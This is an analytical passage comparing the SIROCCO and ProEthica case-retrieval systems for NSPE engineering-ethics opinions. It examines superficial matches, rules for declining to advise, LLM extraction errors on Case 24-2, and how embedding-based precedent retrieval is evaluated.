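Adding one more past case is enough to make the drums example go wrong. In this invented case, a client hires a firm to check a bridge, and the firm hires a testing laboratory. A technician tests the steel, believes that the bridge is dangerous and informs her supervisor, who instructs her to write the report. The supervisor informs the client of the danger, and the client closes the bridge. But he does not inform the client that the technician did the work, and the board has to decide whether he should have given her credit.

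Nobody in this story kept a danger secret, but it contains all six fact types from the earlier example, as the drums case does. With the same weights as before, its surface score is 0.8 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 5.4, the highest in the library. The last column below uses equal weights and divides each score by the lengths of the two lists of counts.

| Past case | Conduct in question | Weighted score | Score divided by lengths |
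|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (invented) | Did not name the technician who did the work | 5.4 | 0.92 |
| 90-5 | Kept quiet about a dangerous apartment building | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| 89-7 | Told no third party about a building's dangerous deficiencies | 3.8 | 0.90 |
| 82-2 | Sent a report on a sound house to an outsider | 1.0 | 0.59 |

If two cases are selected for structural mapping, Case 89-7 is not one of them by either measure. Yet it is arguably the closest of the four to the drums case, and McLaren and Ashley regard it as highly relevant.

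Structural mapping does not rule out the credit case either. Suppose the board tied provision III.9, which requires engineers to give credit where it is due, to two critical facts. The supervisor instructs the technician to write the report, and he does not tell the client that she did the work. In the drums case, Engineer B instructs Technician A to record that the samples exist, and he does not tell the client what Technician A believes. The supervisor corresponds to Engineer B in both pairs of facts, the technicians and clients also correspond, and the events occur in the right order. This mapping has a penalty of 0, while the best mapping for the apartment building has a penalty of 3, even with the added fact that Engineer B believed the samples might be hazardous.

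Adding up the shares of matched critical facts, as before, gives these scores:

| Provision | Without the credit case | With the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| I.1, hold public safety paramount | 1 | None |
| II.1.a, notify others of an overruled judgment and danger | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| II.1.c, do not disclose without consent | 1 | 0.5 |
| III.9, give credit for work | None | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the program now suggests the provision on credit, followed by the one on notifying others. It drops the provisions on public safety and confidentiality, so it does not report that one may override the other. The user still gets Case 90-5 and will find the conflict if she reads that opinion.

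### Where superficial matches come from

In *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* ("CBR" stands for case-based reasoning), McLaren and Ashley (2001) concluded from their own experiments that SIROCCO should sometimes decline to suggest provisions and cases because it lacks the knowledge to suggest relevant ones. Even the most relevant case in a library may not be similar enough to justify any advice. In 1999 SIROCCO's library held 64 of the board's more than 400 opinions, so some problems probably had no good precedent in it.

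In the drums example, the library contained Case 89-7, but the surface stage excluded it. This filter is the easiest fault to repair today, because the program could map every case instead. A past case with three critical facts has 2,184 possible pairings with the drums transcript, so 64 such cases have about 140,000, which is very little work for a modern computer. With six critical facts per case, the total is about 138 million, but A* would not need to examine most of them. Mapping every case would bring back Case 89-7, along with public safety and confidentiality. The provision on credit would stay on the list, however, because it passed the second stage.

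The vocabulary is harder to fix. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes SIROCCO as searching for cases with "similar elements", and in the drums example those elements are events. The fact primitive "does not inform" covers both a supervisor who leaves out a name and one who leaves out a hazard. McLaren and Ashley could have added a primitive such as "conceals a danger from", which would separate the two. But "conceals" is partly a moral judgment, and the person entering the case would have to make that judgment before seeing any precedents.

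Rauch later found that comparing descriptions divided into ethically relevant components recovered more of the precedents the boards cited than comparing the text of the opinions did. This suggests that better descriptions can reduce such errors, although the baseline was ordinary prose, not a vocabulary like SIROCCO's.

Allowing near matches causes a different kind of error, because the board often decides a case on a small difference. In the example, the surface stage treats believing in a danger and knowing of one as a single fact type, and the second stage treats them as a near match with a penalty of 1. This obscures the difference between a suspicion and a confirmed hazard, which matters a great deal for Engineer B. A level of the fact hierarchy that works best on average can still be too broad for a particular problem.

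Finally, SIROCCO has no model of why a fact matters. A code instantiation does not record that the danger mattered because people might be hurt, or what would have made it stop mattering. Suppose an engineer finds a hazard and reports it to the authorities at once, but does not tell his client. *Danger* and *silence* would both have counterparts in the new case, so the program would treat him much like the engineer in Case 89-7, who told his client but no one else. His report to the authorities would not count against the match, because the program checks only for counterparts to the past case's critical facts.

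Some philosophers, called particularists, would expect this to happen with any fixed list of facts. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as treating ethical theories as rules of thumb and evaluating each situation separately. Many of them also think that the same fact can count in favor of an action in one situation and against it in another. Telling the client something is to the supervisor's credit in the bridge case, but in the drums case it is part of what Engineer B did wrong, since his vague warning may have left the client thinking there was nothing more to know. Someone who believes in general principles would see the difficulty too, and would say that the principle is about leaving people in danger and that telling the client matters only when it affects the danger. The program contains neither this principle nor the connection between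 telling the client and the danger.

McLaren and Ashley had been aware of the need for reasons since their work on Truth-Teller. According to *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, a good comparative reasoner should combine abstract knowledge of reasons and principles with adequate attention to a problem's details. SIROCCO represents reasons only through the choice of critical facts.

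### How far the second stage repairs the fault

The main defense of SIROCCO is that surface matching was never meant to identify the right case. Structural mapping then excludes many bad matches by checking the people involved and the order of events. The critical facts also reflect some of the board's judgment. The board did not condemn the apartment engineer for accepting work from an attorney, so the mapping ignores who hired whom. McLaren's ablation experiment is good evidence that this judgment helps.

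But the credit case passes both checks. Its critical facts come from a correct reading of an invented opinion, and they still match the drums case perfectly. The board judges which facts matter to one moral question, so its judgment helps with a new problem only if that problem raises the same question.

A stricter mapping could also compare what people said or left unsaid. Suppose it adds a penalty of 2 when the contents of two facts concern different subjects. The two instructions are similar enough to add no penalty, since both tell a technician to write something down, but a missing name and a missing warning are different subjects, so the credit case would have a penalty of 2. That is still less than the penalty of 3 for the apartment building, where *instruction* has no partner. Dividing each penalty by the number of critical facts doesn't separate the cases either, because it gives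 2/2 = 1 for credit and 3/3 = 1 for the apartment building.

A penalty of 4 would put the apartment building ahead. But choosing 4 requires knowing that the difference between a name and a danger matters more here than a missing instruction does. The same penalty could do harm in another problem. If an engineer left a colleague's name out of a report to hide that the colleague was unqualified, the missing name might be what put people in danger.

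### Rules for declining to advise

McLaren and Ashley responded to weak matches by encoding three *metarules*, which determine whether SIROCCO should offer its suggestions. Each rule uses deeper knowledge of the matching algorithm than the last. This makes sense because the program can detect a hopeless problem from surface scores but needs the details of a mapping to detect a subtler failure.

The rules in the following table are an illustration of that idea and not McLaren and Ashley's own.

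| Level | Illustrative rule | What it stops | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface score | Offer nothing if the best score is below 1 | Advice on a problem unlike anything in the library | The credit case scores 5.4 |
| Mapping | Ignore a past case if its questioned conduct has no counterpart | A comparison that misses what the user asked about | May discard a useful precedent |
| Links | Withhold a provision if another case ties the same matched fact types to an unrelated provision | The suggestion about credit | Works only if the library contains the other link |

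The surface rule helps when a firm hires Engineer D and he then calls to inform it that he won't be coming. The example library has no case about going back on a job. The best scores are 0.8 for the credit case and 0.6 for Case 82-2, where the engineer sent his report on a house to a real estate firm. Without the rule, both would go forward. If the board's link in Case 82-2 has only one critical fact, that the engineer informs an outside firm, Engineer D's call would match it completely, and the program would suggest the provision on confidentiality. A link with a single critical fact can only match completely or not at all, so a high share of matched facts means little.

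The mapping rule is more troublesome because it would discard Case 90-5, the apartment building case, which the user should certainly read. With the original drums transcript, the best-scoring mapping to that case found no match for the questioned silence. This happened because the transcript lacked an inference, but the program cannot tell a missing inference from a bad precedent. It could instead keep the case and warn the user that it found no counterpart for the conduct she asked about.

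The rule about links can catch the credit case. In Case 90-5, an instruction followed by silence made confidentiality relevant, while in the credit case the same two fact types made credit relevant. A program that compared the links could detect that these facts do not settle which provision applies. It would withhold III.9 and keep II.1.a, whose match also includes the danger. But if Case 90-5 were not in the library, nothing would contradict the link to credit, and the program would suggest III.9.

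A superficial match can be strong by every measure the program has, so rules that measure only the strength of a match would not detect it. Those rules work best when the library has a gap and every match is poor.

### Is silence an improvement?

McLaren and Ashley report from their experiments that the metarules could improve the program's overall advice. Whether silence counts as an improvement depends on how the researcher scores it.

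In a hypothetical test of ten problems, the board cited four provisions for each problem and the program suggests six. On six of the problems, three suggestions are correct, for an F₁ of 0.60. On two others only one is correct, for 0.20, and on the last two none are. A metarule then silences the program on exactly the four problems where it scores lowest.

| Way of scoring | Always answers | Silent on four problems |
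|---|---|---|
| Average F₁, with silence counted as 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Average F₁ on answered problems only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F₁ on all suggestions and citations pooled together | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The same perfectly aimed rule makes the program worse on the first measure, much better on the second and slightly better on the last. If silence scores 0, it can never raise the average, because no answer can score lower. Averaging only the answered problems can reward too much silence, since a program can get an excellent score by answering one easy problem and refusing the rest. A fair report would give the share of problems answered next to the score on those problems.

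The right amount of silence also depends on what a bad answer costs the user. Let *p* be the probability that the list is useful, *b* the benefit if it is and *h* the harm if it isn't. Advice is worth giving when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a good list saves an engineer an hour and a bad one wastes ten minutes, the program should answer whenever *p*, the probability that the list is good, exceeds 10/70, or about 0.14, so it should seldom be silent. But if a bad list convinces her that her problem is about credit and she stops looking, the harm might equal four lost hours, and the threshold rises to 240/300, or 0.8. SIROCCO's scores are not probabilities, so someone would first have to work out how often lists with a given score were useful, and a few dozen cases are too few for a very precise estimate.

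An empty list can also mislead, because an engineer may conclude that her problem raises no ethical issue when the program has only failed to find a similar case. Unusual problems are more likely to produce an empty list, and she is also more likely to need help with them. So it seems better to show the most similar cases, state plainly that none is close, and return nothing only for something like Engineer D's phone call.

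### Is retrieval moral reasoning?

Someone who reasons from precedents has to do more than find them. Lawyers *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to a difference that stops it from applying. HYPO, a program for trade secret disputes that Ashley developed in the 1980s, modeled this. It cited a past case for one side, looked for differences favoring the other, and offered counterexamples. It could generate arguments for both sides because its case descriptions recorded which party each factor favored. SIROCCO's links record which facts made a provision relevant, but not whether a fact makes the engineer's conduct better or worse.

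Rauch credits both SIROCCO and Truth-Teller with highlighting ethically relevant similarities and differences, which seems generous to SIROCCO. Its mapping can show that nobody told Engineer B to keep quiet, but not whether this helps or hurts him. The decisive difference between the drums case and the bridge case is that the supervisor at the bridge reported the danger. The mapping leaves out his report because it is not one of the critical facts in the dispute over credit.

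Wallach suggests using SIROCCO and Truth-Teller together, since Truth-Teller highlights the differences between two scenarios. SIROCCO could find a precedent for the drums case, and Truth-Teller could then compare that precedent with Engineer B's half-truth to his client. Wallach thinks a user could move from one program to the other easily enough, but the user would have to describe the problem twice because the programs represent cases differently.

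McLaren answers such criticism by saying that SIROCCO supports human reasoners and leaves the judgment to them. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the program as using casuistry, but SIROCCO only finds similar situations, and the user does the rest.

Programs that do reach conclusions have usually dealt with easier subjects. Wallach describes MedEthEx, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson and Chris Armen that evaluates whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment that the doctor believes would save the patient's life. It deals with only 16 possible cases, so the designers can inspect every one and decide which considerations matter. The NSPE board's opinions cover too many kinds of conduct for that, so it is reasonable for the program and the user to share the work.

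The division does not excuse superficial matches, because choosing which cases to compare is part of moral reasoning, and the user has handed that part to the program. If the program shows her a dispute over credit, she will see within a minute that it has nothing to do with her drums and can ignore it. But she can't correct the omission of Case 89-7, because her list gives no sign that the case exists.

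## How ProEthica extracts and compares the same opinions with language models

ProEthica uses a language model to do most of the encoding that SIROCCO's users did by hand. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber developed it at Drexel University, and they state in *ProEthica* that it builds on McLaren's 2003 article. Both systems work on opinions from the same board. McLaren and Ashley wanted to help engineers and students and designed their program not to give verdicts, while Rauch and Weber want to help professional ethics committees determine whether someone acted ethically.

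ProEthica also extends an earlier project on professional roles. *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a program that makes decisions a professional would normally make. The method checks whether a decision follows the formal rules and, if it doesn't, whether similar past decisions justify the departure. The paper demonstrates it on guidelines for military medical triage.

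### Nine components and an ontology

ProEthica describes a case with nine types of component, which Rauch and Weber took from earlier work in computational ethics. A person's role generates abstract principles, which specify concrete obligations. States and resources describe the situation in which the obligations apply. Events lead people to act, and capabilities and constraints help keep their actions consistent with their obligations.

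The table briefly defines each component and gives the number of entities (individual items) that Rauch and Weber report for Case 24-2, along with one of their examples.

| Pass | Component | Meaning | Number | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles | Positions that carry duties | 4 | Engineer |
| 1 | States | Conditions that hold in the case | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| 1 | Resources | Knowledge available to the people involved | 29 | NSPE Code II.1.a |
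| 2 | Principles | Abstract ethical standards | 18 | Hold paramount public safety |
| 2 | Obligations | Specific duties | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| 2 | Constraints | Limits on what someone may do | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| 2 | Capabilities | Things someone is able to do | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| 3 | Events | Happenings that prompt action | 3 | Client requests AI design |
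| 3 | Actions | Things a professional does | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

A language model asked simply to list the ethical considerations in an opinion might call something a duty in one case and a principle in the next. ProEthica limits this variation with an *ontology*, a set of defined concepts and the relations between them. In each pass, the program looks up the definitions of the components it needs, and the model's output has to fit them. Some extracted entities match classes already in the ontology. The program presents the rest as new, and a person reviews them.

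The vocabulary can therefore grow, as SIROCCO's did when McLaren and Ashley added terms. The ontology has three layers, and its architecture separates engineering-specific content from the extraction and reasoning methods. Rauch and Weber plan to extend the system to medicine and law.

McLaren started from the premise that nobody could define a principle well enough for a program to apply it by deduction. The ontology does contain definitions, but they mainly need to specify what kind of thing an obligation is. An engineer who understands that definition may still not know whether she is obliged to report some drums.

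### Case 24-2 in three passes

Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on Case 24-2, which the board explains in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report for Client W on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the site's infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A put the client's information into open-source AI software that was new to the market, then checked the resulting report thoroughly but gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

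The board found that Engineer A was competent to write the report and had verified the text, but had exposed the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but Engineer A was at fault for not keeping "responsible charge" of them, which means taking an active part in the engineering from start to finish. The board also concluded that engineers need not tell a client about their use of AI unless a contract requires it. But in its discussion, the board had said that the software's contribution warranted disclosure under provision III.9, on giving credit, so a program that extracts obligations from this opinion has to handle two different answers about disclosure.

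ProEthica's first pass extracts 49 entities describing the people and their circumstances. The user reviews them, edits two definitions and approves one new class. The second pass builds on those results and produces 74 entities about what the people ought to do, are not allowed to do or could do. The user changes three definitions and approves two classes. The third pass adds ten events and actions, with 12 temporal relations and six causal chains, such as one from a lack of competence to a violated obligation. The user adjusts one chain and saves the result. The entity, event and action counts add up to 133, although Rauch and Weber report a total of 134.

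The program then looks for conflicts among the entities. In Case 24-2 it identifies two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between timely delivery and validation. It also lists five things Engineer A could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Finally, it produces an interactive scenario with a timeline, four participants, decision points and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

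This record is far more detailed than SIROCCO's 14 facts for the drums case. The causal chains also let ProEthica record that one thing happened because of another, which ETL could not do. But the detail is not very selective. The board's opinion refers to nine provisions of the code, while the program lists 18 principles, 18 obligations and 18 constraints. Some of these probably overlap, since the rule against working outside one's competence could appear as all three. The board's decision about the plans depended mainly on one failure of oversight, and the counts don't distinguish that failure from everything else in the opinion.

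### Checking the examples against the opinion

Several of the published examples fit the opinion poorly. "Client requests AI design" is listed as an event, but the client asked only for a design, and Engineer A chose to use AI. Provision II.1.a applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgment, which didn't happen here, and the board did not refer to that provision. "Uses AI without verification" is too strong for the plans, which Engineer A reviewed briefly, and is wrong about the report.

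The most serious mismatch is "Engineer lacks AI competence". The board wrote that Engineer A "is not incompetent" and based its criticism of the plans on inadequate oversight. It used this distinction to separate the case from Case 98-3, in which an engineer ordered a CD-ROM that promised to make design as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered to design and build facilities without any experience of such work. A more charitable reading of the label is that Engineer A had never used the software before and did not know everything it could do.

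Rauch and Weber do not state whether their examples are the model's exact output or shortened labels for readers, so these mismatches don't establish an error rate. The mismatches do show that the ontology can't prevent the model from extracting events that didn't happen. "Client requests AI design" fits the definition of an event and would pass any check on form, so the only way to find the error is to compare it with the opinion, in which the client made no such request.

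Errors can also spread, because each pass builds on the one before. Here the supposed lack of competence reappears in a causal chain, and the program then classifies the case under a pattern called "ai competence boundary violation". An engineer who read only that label would learn the wrong lesson, since the board would also have criticized an AI expert who reviewed the plans just as casually.

Human review is supposed to catch such errors. In the demonstration, the user edits five definitions, approves three classes and adjusts one causal chain. Most of these changes concern the vocabulary, which is also what the review loop governs according to Rauch's dissertation. To check the facts, a reviewer would have to compare more than a hundred entities with the opinion and notice anything the model had left out. Reviewing a plausible list is quicker than writing one, but it probably makes people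 less attentive to what is missing.

Researchers could measure the model's errors by comparing the entities it extracts from a sample of opinions with lists that people made independently. They could also run the model several times on the same opinion to see whether its results vary, since language models can give different answers to the same request.

### Comparing one component at a time

ProEthica compares cases using *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A standard measure of the similarity between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, as with lists of fact counts. Different fact types in a list of counts match only if somebody has put them in the same class, whereas an embedding model can give "withholds a warning" and "keeps quiet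 about a hazard" similar vectors without anyone having classified them.

The simplest way to use embeddings is to make one vector for a whole section of an opinion, such as the facts or the discussion. Arulanandam and de Silva (2026) refine this approach in *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval*. They use a language model to divide each judgment into facts, issues, decision and reasoning. Their program searches whole documents first and then compares corresponding sections.

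A section can still cover several subjects. The discussion in Case 24-2 deals with competence, confidentiality, credit and public safety, and a single vector blends them. If that vector closely matches the vector for another discussion, the user can't tell which subject the two discussions share. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber therefore embed the entities for each of the nine components separately. A user can then look at the principles two cases share or at how their actions differ, and trace a score back to the entities that produced it.

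The three precedents the board cited in Case 24-2 show why this could be useful. In Case 90-6, the board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting. Case 98-3 is the one about the CD-ROM. The board cited Case 83-3 for the rule that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others. The similarity scores below are invented, and the last column is a plain average.

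| Precedent | Principles | States | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-6, computer-assisted drafting | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 98-3, CD-ROM | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 83-3, credit for others' work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

Case 83-3 ranks last by average score and might not make the list. It has little in common with Case 24-2 except one duty, but the board cited it for that duty. When a user ranks the cases by principles alone, Case 83-3 comes first. She can then check that the score comes from two entities about giving credit, not from two vague statements about professionalism.

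The score of 0.8 for states in Case 98-3 shows a weakness of embeddings, which often handle negation poorly. "Has experience in design" and "has no experience in design" can have similar vectors because they concern the same subject, but the board treated this difference as important. Tracing the score would let the user see the two entities side by side and notice that they conflict, but the ranking would already have counted them as similar. If the model had wrongly extracted "lacks competence" for both engineers, tracing the score would not reveal the conflict.

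### The test on 119 cases

Rauch reported in a 2025 paper that an earlier version of the system matched professional standards better than a language model's unaided answers, but gave no figures. The chapter on component-aware retrieval describes a more informative test on 119 cases. Methods that used the structured descriptions recovered the board's cited precedents at three to eight times the rate of random selection, and they outperformed section embedding.

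The usefulness of such a program depends on how many cases it lists. If it searches the other 118 cases and suggests ten, a random list of the same length would include any given precedent with probability 10/118, or about 8.5 percent. Three to eight times that rate is 25 to 68 percent. For a case with three cited precedents, such as 24-2, the program would find between 0.8 and 2 of them on average. If it suggested only five cases, it would include a given precedent 13 to 34 percent of the time. An engineer would use a program that finds 68 percent of precedents quite differently from one that finds 13 percent, although both fall within three to eight times the random rate.

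The multiple also can't stay high as the list grows. Under the same assumptions, a list of 15 cases could not reach eight times the random rate even if it contained every cited precedent, because 118/15 is less than eight.

The advantage over section embedding is better evidence for the design because somebody might actually use section embedding. It suggests that the structured descriptions retain something that ordinary prose obscures. But ProEthica both rewrites an opinion as short, standardized entities and compares the components separately, so either difference could explain the advantage. A researcher could test this by embedding all the entities as one text and rerunning the comparison. If the results were just as good, the gain would come from the rewriting, and the separate components would be useful mainly for explaining a match.

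It also matters what the model reads. A decided case includes the board's discussion, and the discussion in Case 24-2 names all three precedents and explains the principles that connect them. Hindsight is easier to avoid here than with human transcribers, because a researcher can simply leave the discussion out of the model's input. (The model may still have seen the opinion in training, because NSPE publishes its cases online.)

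Rauch's dissertation also reports a study in which evaluators with engineering training judged five analytical views that the program builds from the extracted entities. They found each view helpful for analyzing a case. This is encouraging because the system can produce 133 entities from a short opinion, and the views evidently made that material manageable. The study doesn't show that the evaluators would have noticed a mistaken entity.

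### Comparing the two systems

| | SIROCCO | ProEthica |
|---|---|---|
| Who encodes a case | A person, in a restricted language | A language model, with a person reviewing |
| Vocabulary | 190 fact primitives in 1999 | Ontology classes for nine components |
| How norms connect to facts | Each provision has its own critical facts | Causal chains connect some facts to obligations |
| What retrieval compares | Fact types, then people and the order of events | Vectors for the entities in each component |
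| What explains a match | Facts and people paired with those in a past case | The entities that produced each score |

ProEthica's clearest advantage is that adding a case takes less work. A language model can process a new opinion as soon as NSPE publishes it, and reprocess the old ones if the ontology changes. An engineer with a new problem doesn't have to learn ETL either.

SIROCCO seems to compare structure more carefully, because its second stage checks who did what and in what order. ProEthica records the participants and the order of events, but its retrieval, as Rauch and Weber describe it, compares the nine components, which do not include relations of time and cause. In that respect it resembles a much more flexible version of SIROCCO's surface stage. Two cases could match well on states and actions even if the same person knew of the danger and kept quiet in one case, while in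 the other one person knew and another kept quiet.

This may matter less than it seems. McLaren and Ashley found that the order of events did not improve retrieval, and a committee that reads the retrieved opinions will see who did what. The lack of critical facts probably matters more, given the result of McLaren's ablation. ProEthica's causal chains contain similar information, so a natural next experiment would be to use them to give more weight to the facts that the board relied on.

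Nobody can rank the two systems by their published results. McLaren scored SIROCCO's suggestions of both provisions and past cases, while Rauch and Weber's figure for ProEthica covers only precedents. The baselines also differed, with SIROCCO compared to a full-text program and ProEthica to section embedding.

Multiples of the random rate are particularly hard to compare between libraries of different sizes. Suppose a program finds 30 percent of the cited precedents with a list of ten. If it chooses from 118 cases, that is about 3.5 times the random rate. If it did equally well with 649 cases, roughly NSPE's current total, the multiple would be about 19, although the user would find no more of the precedents she needed. A fair comparison would give both programs the same test problems, library and list length. A language model could perhaps learn to write ETL, so a researcher could also run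 SIROCCO's matching on the model's transcripts to find out whether careful mapping still helps when no person has prepared the cases.

### Is a traceable match a morally relevant one?

An engineer can reject a bad match more easily if she can trace its score. If she is worried about drums and the program retrieves a dispute over credit, she can see that the similarity comes from roles and actions and that the principles differ. With a single score for a whole section, she would have to read the opinion to find that out.

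But the trace explains only how the program arrived at its score. It can show that two cases both contain the principle of holding public safety paramount, though this principle could appear in a large share of the board's cases without deciding them. Whether a shared entity is labeled a "principle" or a "state" does not settle how important it is. In the comparison with Case 98-3, the engineer's experience, which is a state, mattered because the two cases differed on it.

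A new fact can also reverse the importance of an old one, as danger did with confidentiality in Case 90-5. Philosophers and logicians call reasoning *defeasible* when further information can overturn its conclusion. KI 2026's *Accepted Papers* lists a paper by Rauch on representing professional ethics this way. Similarity scores have no obvious way to capture such reversals, since one decisive difference among a hundred shared entities barely lowers an average.

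A researcher could use the board's opinions to test relevance more directly than by counting recovered citations. When the board follows or distinguishes a precedent, it often states the fact that led it to do so. The researcher could collect those facts and check how often they appear among the entities that ProEthica presents as the main similarities and differences. For Cases 24-2 and 98-3, ProEthica would pass if it listed the engineers' experience as a difference.
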